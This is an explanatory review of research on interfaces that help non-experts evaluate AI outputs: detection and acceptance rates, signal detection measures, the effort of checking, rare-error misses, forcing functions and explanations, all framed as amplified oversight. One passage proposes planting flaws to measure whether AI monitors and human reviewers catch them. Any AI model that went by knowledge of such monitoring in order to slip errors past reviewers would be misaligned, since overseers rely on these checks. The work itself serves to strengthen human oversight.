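# Interface and presentation design that helps non-experts evaluate complex AI outputs

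## The evaluator's task and how an aid is measured

People who use AI systems often have to judge outputs on subjects they know little about. An interface can help them by adding the sources behind an answer, an explanation, coloured marks on doubtful sentences, a confidence figure, or a list of faults from a second model. Researchers in human-computer interaction and AI safety test whether these additions make judgements more accurate. The *evaluator* is the person judging the output, and an *aid* is anything the interface adds to help them judge it.

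In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked members of an online panel to check single sentences from a chatbot's answers. In their example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot replies that algae bloom where the water holds plenty of phosphorus and nitrogen, and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Someone who knows a little biology can tell at once that the last sentence is accurate. Someone who doesn't has to work out what "these elements" refers to, search the web, judge whether the page they find is reliable, and then decide whether "fertilizer" is a fair word for a nutrient in a lake. On 1,918 such sentences, panel members working without an aid were right 75.1% of the time.

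Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rated highly. If evaluators approve fluent falsehoods, the model learns to produce more of them. Developers also use human ratings to find out how often a finished model is wrong. Anyone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a rash is also evaluating its output, without being trained to do so. *Scalable oversight* is the effort to keep human supervision effective as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. Jain and colleagues prefer the term *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to strengthen people's ability to oversee AI, because "scalable" can also mean just handling a large number of outputs.

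### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| Output is wrong | Missed error (over-reliance) | Detected error |

Two numbers summarise an evaluator's record. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs the evaluator rejects. The *acceptance rate*, a, is the share of right outputs the evaluator accepts, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − a. Both are needed, because an evaluator who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but an acceptance rate of zero.

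*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. These terms can be ambiguous when the aid itself contains an AI's opinion. Suppose a chatbot's sentence is false and a separate checking model marks it as false. An evaluator who passes the sentence anyway over-relies on the chatbot and under-relies on the checker. Definitions also differ in their baseline. Jain and colleagues count every mistake people make when the checker is right as under-reliance. When the checker is wrong, they count as over-reliance only the mistakes beyond those that unaided people make on the same items. Some under-reliance is therefore nearly certain, while over-reliance can be zero, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

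### Overall accuracy and the break-even point

Let p be the share of outputs that are right. The evaluator's overall accuracy is then

A = p·a + (1 − p)·d

With p at 90%, someone who accepts everything scores 90% and catches nothing.

Now take an aid that makes people readier to accept. In this invented example, unaided evaluators accept 80% of right outputs and catch 60% of wrong ones; with the aid they accept 90% and catch 40%. Write Δa for the gain in a (0.10) and Δd for the loss in d (0.20). The aid changes overall accuracy by

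p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δd

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = Δd / (Δa + Δd) = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

The aid raises evaluators' accuracy when more than two thirds of the outputs are right and lowers it when fewer are. Accuracy rises from 78% to 85% when 90% of the outputs are right, but falls from 70% to 65% when half are. A laboratory test on an even mix of right and wrong outputs and a field trial on a good model could therefore give opposite results for the same aid.

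At p = 0.9, a hundred of every thousand outputs are wrong. The aid gains seven points overall because it cuts false alarms from 180 to 90, although it raises missed errors from 40 to 60. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the break-even share becomes k·Δd / (Δa + k·Δd). For k = 10 it is about 95%, so the aid does net harm at p = 0.9.

The values of a and d change with p because people react to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues built errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the output of a diagram-making AI. In their experiment with 577 people, seeing more errors reduced use of the AI. Applying a and d from an experiment to a setting with a very different error rate is therefore guesswork.

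### Discrimination and bias

The invented aid made people more willing to accept outputs. Percentage accuracy mixes this effect with any change in their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the supervision of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

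Take a wrong output as the "signal". Every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the evaluator, and wrong ones arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The evaluator rejects an output when suspicion passes a threshold, the *criterion*. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime" (no relation to the detection rate d), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the point where the curves cross. With H for the hit rate (here the detection rate), F for the false-alarm rate, and Z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve,

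d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case with a hit rate of .9332 and a false-alarm rate of .3085. The Z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. A negative c means that a person tends to report a signal, which for someone evaluating AI outputs means tending to call an output wrong.

For the invented aid, the same formulas give a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29 without the aid (H = .60, F = .20), and a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77 with it (H = .40, F = .10). Discrimination has not improved and is, if anything, slightly worse. All of the seven-point gain at p = 0.9 comes from a higher threshold for rejecting, and telling people that nine outputs in ten are right might have achieved the same gain. Such a shift can still be useful, because some evaluators start off too suspicious, and the best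 criterion depends on how common the signal is and how good or bad each outcome is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. But unlike better discrimination, which helps at any error rate, the shift stops helping when the error rate changes.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured such a shift. Its 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other readings. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between groups, but the criterion did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present (c was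 lower by 0.19 to 0.34), while those who only explored the evidence stayed close to the unaided group. Task knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but not with a different criterion. Participants were looking for themes in a puzzle rather than faults in an AI output, and with 20 trials per person, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. Still, it clearly shows that an interface can change which mistakes people make with little change in their overall score.

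The definition of the signal varies between papers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following right advice as a hit, so a positive c in their work means reluctance to follow the AI. If wrong outputs are the signal, a positive c means reluctance to reject. The measure d′ is free of bias only if the signal and noise curves are both normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain yes-or-no answers cannot test whether they are. Graded confidence ratings can test this, and they also yield a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate over many thresholds. The area under that curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination) measures sensitivity without depending on one threshold.

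### Complementarity

If an AI can produce a verdict of its own, an evaluator using it should be more accurate than the AI alone as well as the unaided evaluator. This is called *complementarity*: person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, combinations did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or AI alone by 0.23.

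Most of those experiments had people choose among fixed options, as evaluators do, and in these the shortfall was 0.27. The combination beat the better party by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments in the pool used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is discouraging for non-experts, who need an aid that works when the AI knows more than they do. Adding an explanation or a confidence figure made no significant difference on average, though the effects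 varied greatly between studies and the pool predates most work on chatbots.

People can under-rely on AI as well as over-rely on it. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, Berger and colleagues examined cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where the AI was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements. By these figures, people ended up right in just over half of them, and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. They resisted bad advice mostly because they tended to resist the AI's advice in general.

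Keeping the person's judgement separate from the AI's until the end seems to help. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. It beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooled diagnoses from people and machines beat either group alone because the two make different errors. Their errors may become more alike once one party sees the other's answer. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes nurses who easily handled routine cases that an algorithm got wrong, but misjudged the same kind of case when the algorithm's misleading prediction was on the screen.

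### Why preference and trust are poor substitutes

Measuring a and d takes many trials with known answers. Asking people which interface they prefer, or how much they trust it, is much easier. But a trust score averages over correct and incorrect outputs, so a higher score is an improvement only if the added trust is in the correct ones.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the shortcuts directly. Crowd workers looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a set share of the nutrients, and it was right three times in four. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, a *proxy task* that researchers often use to test explanations in place of the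 judgement that matters. People predicted equally well with either explanation (64%), and 62% of them preferred the photographs.

In the other experiment, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and people trusted the lists more. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. When the AI was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, too close to tell apart. Weighted by the AI's 75% accuracy, overall scores were about 73% for the lists and 74% for the photographs. These averages hide the fifteen-point gap in how often people caught the AI's errors, and most people preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching those errors.

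Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting an AI's decision requires studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. When they asked 11 more people to judge meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Having to talk had probably made them think harder. The samples are small and the AI's errors always came at the same positions in the sequence, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

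### Where the known errors come from

To compute a or d, an experimenter must know which outputs are wrong, and there are several imperfect ways to find out.

Expert labels are the obvious source of ground truth. Jain and colleagues had three raters specially trained in fact-checking label every sentence, and took the majority view. This keeps the outputs realistic, but a majority of experts can be mistaken, and an evaluator who was right is then scored as wrong. The method is also weakest where oversight is hardest. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and doubt that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, have any good source of labels even now.

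Experimenters can instead plant errors in sound material, so they know exactly how many there are to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Planted errors may not resemble real ones, however. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and says nobody knows how they compare with the errors in real papers. The choice of errors matters a great deal, because the seven that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting something instead of inserting a mistake. The test gives a detection rate but did not measure false alarms.

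Natural mistakes avoid the artificiality of planted ones, but someone has to find them first, and any that are missed are counted as correct outputs. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both kinds to assess an AI that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers reviewed the AI's 316 flags on real papers and confirmed 263, which shows how often a flag is right. Because this doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed, they also planted 90 errors, and it found 60% of them.

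Even when the errors are known, an experimenter has to decide what counts as catching one. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts discriminated fairly well in the disagreement they expressed. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1, which is close to that of the invented evaluators above. But they hardly discriminated at all when they had the chance to change their own ratings, which they did in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

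## The effort of checking and how an interface changes it

Looking for errors in an AI's output takes time and attention, while accepting the output takes almost none. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI for this reason. People can engage with a task, by doing it themselves or verifying the AI's answer, or they can go along with the AI. They weigh the benefit they expect from each option against the effort it takes, mostly without being aware of it.

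### When a check pays

A simple inequality expresses the idea. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong (the previous section used p for the share that is right), q the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and C the cost of checking. A check pays when

p·q·L > C

Suppose that one output in ten is wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and a missed error costs the evaluator $2. Checking an output then saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $2, or 10 cents. If the evaluator's time is worth $12 an hour, a one-minute check costs 20 cents, which is more than it saves. Shortening the check to 20 seconds lowers its cost to just under 7 cents and makes it worthwhile.

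L is the evaluator's own loss. When a crowd worker approves a false medical claim, the patient is harmed and the worker loses a small payment at most, so a check that the patient would badly want may not be worth the worker's effort. People also act on their beliefs about p and q, which can be far off. The inequality leaves out the risk that someone who checks may talk themselves out of a right answer.

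Non-experts can have a low chance of catching an error (q) however long they look. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a valid entry, although the rules were on the screen. An aid for errors of that kind has to raise q as well as lower the effort of checking (C).

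### The maze studies

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no easier way to check the AI's answer. They built a task that let them vary both kinds of effort. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation showed the AI's path from the start to its suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and some comparisons reused groups from earlier studies.

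| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted path | Without a path, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced it on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Path highlighted on the maze, or written out as a list of turns | Over-reliance was higher with the written path on medium and hard mazes. |
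| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How plainly the path showed a crossed wall (hard mazes) | Over-reliance was 0% when the path turned blue beyond the wall. |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze (hard mazes) | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance. |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up to get the path | People gave up more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one. |

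The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people who had it over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. To check it, they would have had to trace the turns across the maze one by one. The fifty-fold bonus in the fourth study reduced over-reliance, but less than the highlighted path did. On the scale of the statistical model, the bonus had an effect of 0.93 and the highlighted path an effect of 2.47. In the fifth study, people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the path for fewer credits. The lower amount was adjusted until they had no preference. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on medium mazes than on easy ones.

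The 0% in the third study comes from 15 people who each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could easily be several per cent. The prediction for medium mazes in the first study also failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on over-reliance and did not set out to measure false alarms. However, overall accuracy on hard mazes rose with the highlighted path, so any extra false alarms were too few to cancel the gain.

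A larger doubt is how closely mazes resemble other tasks. A path through a maze is a complete proof that anyone can check by eye, and it exposed all of the AI's errors. Few explanations of a medical or legal answer are as complete or as easy to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

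### Automation bias, anchoring and habit

Psychologists have another explanation for unchecked acceptance, in which people don't weigh the effort of checking against the reward. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's recommendations. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, even after thinking about the question. People can also form a general opinion of an AI and accept its answers out of habit, without examining each one. If this explanation is right, making checking easier or increasing the reward should make little difference, but the order in which people see information should matter a lot.

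The maze results favour the cost-benefit account. Over-reliance was lower with a 50-cent bonus than with a 1-cent bonus, whereas anchoring should have about the same effect at either amount. The written path also did not increase over-reliance, although it should have if, as some researchers had proposed, people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

Beck and colleagues tested several of these ideas together, with more mixed results. They required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants rejected fewer figures, as the cost-benefit account predicts. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment. The added effort changed participants' criterion for rejecting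 a figure, much as the AI recommendations changed people's criterion in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

The order of the figures, by contrast, made no clear difference. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start did about as well on the remaining seven as those who saw three right ones. This is evidence against the idea that people form a habit in the first few minutes, although Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

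Half of the participants could also win a bonus, but the bonus had no clear effect either. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate tenth, an average of 7.5p per person for ten tables that took nearly a minute each. Few people would check harder for less than a penny a table, so this result is weak evidence against the cost-benefit account.

People's general attitude to AI mattered more than any of the three manipulations. Sceptics caught more wrong figures and rejected more right ones, but were more accurate overall. This fits both accounts, because a favourable attitude may be a habit of deference or a belief that p is low.

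Attention seems to affect checking in a way that neither money nor effort explains. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a single success is very little evidence about an agent's error rate, and someone estimating that rate sensibly would be unlikely to relax so fast.

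### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the miss rates as 7% when half of the images contained a target and 30% when one in a hundred did.

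Later experiments found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

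Asking more people does not necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency, which here was to miss cancerous cells.

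Part of the effect is that the students reasonably required more evidence before flagging a cell. They knew the proportion in advance, and when nine in ten cells are harmless, a doubtful one probably is too. Lapses of attention also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

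The effort of checking would by itself produce a similar pattern, even in a perfectly rational checker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models someone checking AI drafts. If a draft has a defect, finding it takes 5 minutes on average. Repairing it takes another 10 minutes, while missing it loses 600 minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an unfound defect remains is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The checker should stop at that point, so about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect whether the AI is poor or fairly good. The checker therefore misses about 8.5% of defects when one draft in ten is defective, and about 85% when one in a hundred is. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective to begin with, the checker doesn't check at all.

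In this model, a better AI speeds up the work but does not reduce the defects left in it, until the AI is good enough that nobody should check it. Making checking easier does reduce them, because it lowers the threshold for checking. Overestimating the AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. Someone who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed defects are counted, while overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Learning the true rate also takes a long time, since a person must check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect to be 95% sure that it is below 0.85%. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When told that the drafts had ten times fewer errors than they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures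 and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Detection rates should therefore fall as AI errors become rarer, and laboratory results will overstate them because errors are common in the studies. The AI in the maze studies was wrong one time in five, and four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored people were wrong. The total number of missed errors can still fall. With Wolfe's numbers, people miss 35 targets per thousand images when half of the images contain one, and 3 when one in a hundred does. But each hour of checking then catches very few errors. Most of the direct evidence comes from searching pictures, and the size of the effect for someone reading an AI's answer is uncertain.

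### Planted errors and payment

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by planting some. Suppose one real output in a hundred is wrong and the organisation adds ten planted errors to every hundred outputs. The evaluator now faces 11 wrong outputs in 110, or one in ten. If the evaluator learns of each planted error they missed and loses something for missing it, their expected gain from a check rises tenfold. However, the evaluator also spends time judging planted material and probably raises more false alarms.

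*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets in visual search, including pairing up searchers and making people respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but false alarms also rose. The failure of slower responses suggests that extra time alone does little to help someone who expects to find nothing.

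Epping and colleagues tried a similar method on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical images. Labellers saw unlabelled cell images, 20% of them cancerous, mixed with images whose answers were known. The known images were used to give labellers feedback and rank them on a leaderboard. For some labellers 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, and for others 50%. The 50% mix reduced misses in the unlabelled images, although those images were no different. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and let the researchers correct the remaining bias by rescaling the answers.

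Planting test cases takes time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them in breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Planted errors also test the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their own research work and measure the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. AI monitors already do most of this reviewing, and a low detection rate among the humans would show that they could no longer take over if the monitors failed. But frequent planting would make the reviewers more alert, so the measured rate would overstate how well they normally review. The planted errors can include omissions as well as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians caught both at about the same rate.

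Paying for accuracy raises L directly. It worked in the maze study, where each correct answer earned up to 50 cents, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. It had no effect in the emissions experiment, where the average stake was tiny. An employer who pays this way also needs planted errors or expert labels to score the judgements.

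### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing functions* are interventions at the moment of decision that interrupt quick, automatic judgement. In medicine, they have long taken the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In an AI interface, they mostly work by making the AI's answer harder to get, so that accepting it unread also takes effort.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. For each photograph of a meal, their 199 crowd workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. One forcing design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them revise. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and the third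 made them wait 30 seconds to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation from the start, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Each person used two of the interfaces.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
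| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When people saw an ordinary explanation, they missed almost all of the AI's errors, including many they would have avoided on their own. The forcing designs more than tripled their success on the meals the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than they did without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost most of this gain by also following the AI's good advice less often. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that people were correct on roughly 72% of the rest with an ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing.

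The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. If the people who answered first were near the group average, many of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Saving effort cannot explain the switch, because they had already done the work. They may have deferred to the AI, or they may have sensibly trusted it because it was right far more often than they were. In Berger and colleagues' procedure, a second person settles disagreements, so the decision does not fall to someone who has to overrule either themselves or the AI.

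People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were slightly lower, but not significantly. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and this correlation is better evidence that people dislike what helps them.

The gain also differed between people with higher and lower *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into halves by this measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and the replacement right from 2% to 11% in the upper half. The rise in the lower half, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both halves improved about equally at choosing the ingredient alone. The upper half also liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

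### Tests with language models

A language model's output is longer than a suggested ingredient, so people can seldom produce their own version before reading it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore put the forcing step after the output. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of writing by OpenAI's GPT-4o, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews, each shown with the plan the model had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step, that carried over into the writing. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

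Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the group with the assumptions question had lower odds of judging correctly than the control group. The evidence for their recommendation of that question is therefore weak. The control group was also already doing some of the thinking, since everyone rated how ready the output was for use both before and after the forcing step. Neither question made a fault easier to find or recognise, so p·q·L and C changed little.

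Moving the means of checking closer to the user changes how much effort checking takes. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people clicked on a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own study, 208 non-experts judged a language model's verdicts on factual claims, with the evidence one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information they had. They used it less often when the model also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

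## Written explanations of an answer

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. In an example from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a chatbot is asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. It answers no, explaining that Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million, which makes 48%. An evaluator who probably couldn't judge the answer alone can look up the two figures and do the division herself. But she may instead see the figures, conclude that the chatbot knows its subject, and accept the answer without checking. She accepts a right answer either way, so checking makes a difference only when the answer is wrong.

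An explanation of this kind argues that the answer is right. It need not describe how the model arrived at it.

### The hope for explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, hoped that explanations would show people when to doubt a recommendation, for instance because the stated reasons made no sense. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, since people who saw recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often, including blind trust, would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI scored 87% by itself.

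Bansal and colleagues therefore picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Workers who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for LSAT questions. A researcher wrote the arguments because no automatic method could yet produce reasonable ones, and also wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone.

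People with the AI's help were more accurate than either the AI or unaided people on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence figure did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% with an explanation added. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

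Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice alongside its first. In a pilot, this made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. A version that explained both choices only when the AI was unsure made people more willing to disagree with the AI in those cases. It didn't significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because people who stop trusting the AI still have to find the right answer themselves.

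### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld, two members of that team, later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. For example, finding a way to colour a network of linked dots with three colours so that no two linked dots match can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring takes only one look at each link. A highlighted path makes the answer to a maze similarly easy to check, which is why it worked so well in the experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the AI found the answer.

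Readers can also easily check the steps of a written calculation, but they can still miss a false starting fact, and non-experts are the least likely to recognise one. Kim and colleagues gave people a puzzle about laying rice on a Go board, starting with a single grain and doubling the number from one square to the next. On a board with n squares, the last holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains, and anyone patient can follow the doubling, but ChatGPT made a wrong assumption about the size of the board. One participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the error only after looking at sources.

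Many explanations don't help the reader check the answer. An AI might predict that a student will pass a course and cite the student's good health and few absences, but both facts can be true of a student who fails. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of this sort on 320 people. Participants predicted students' results or strangers' incomes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction didn't change the participants' accuracy. With a neutrally worded explanation, they followed the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

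An explanation can also let people verify one answer but not its opposite. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no valid path. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't answer it, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Advice often requires the same kind of comparison, since an explanation of why a treatment suits a patient doesn't show whether another would suit them better.

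Fok and Weld support the theory by listing 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations made it possible to verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The split is clean enough to raise doubts about the sorting, which Fok and Weld did themselves, knowing the results. One of the five successes is a quiz-game study that Bansal and colleagues had listed among the failures.

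### Effects on right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how explanations from a modern chatbot affect whether people accept right and wrong answers. Each of 308 American adults answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got any given one right. Theta was wrong half of the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but could not search the web, and they never learned whether Theta had been right.

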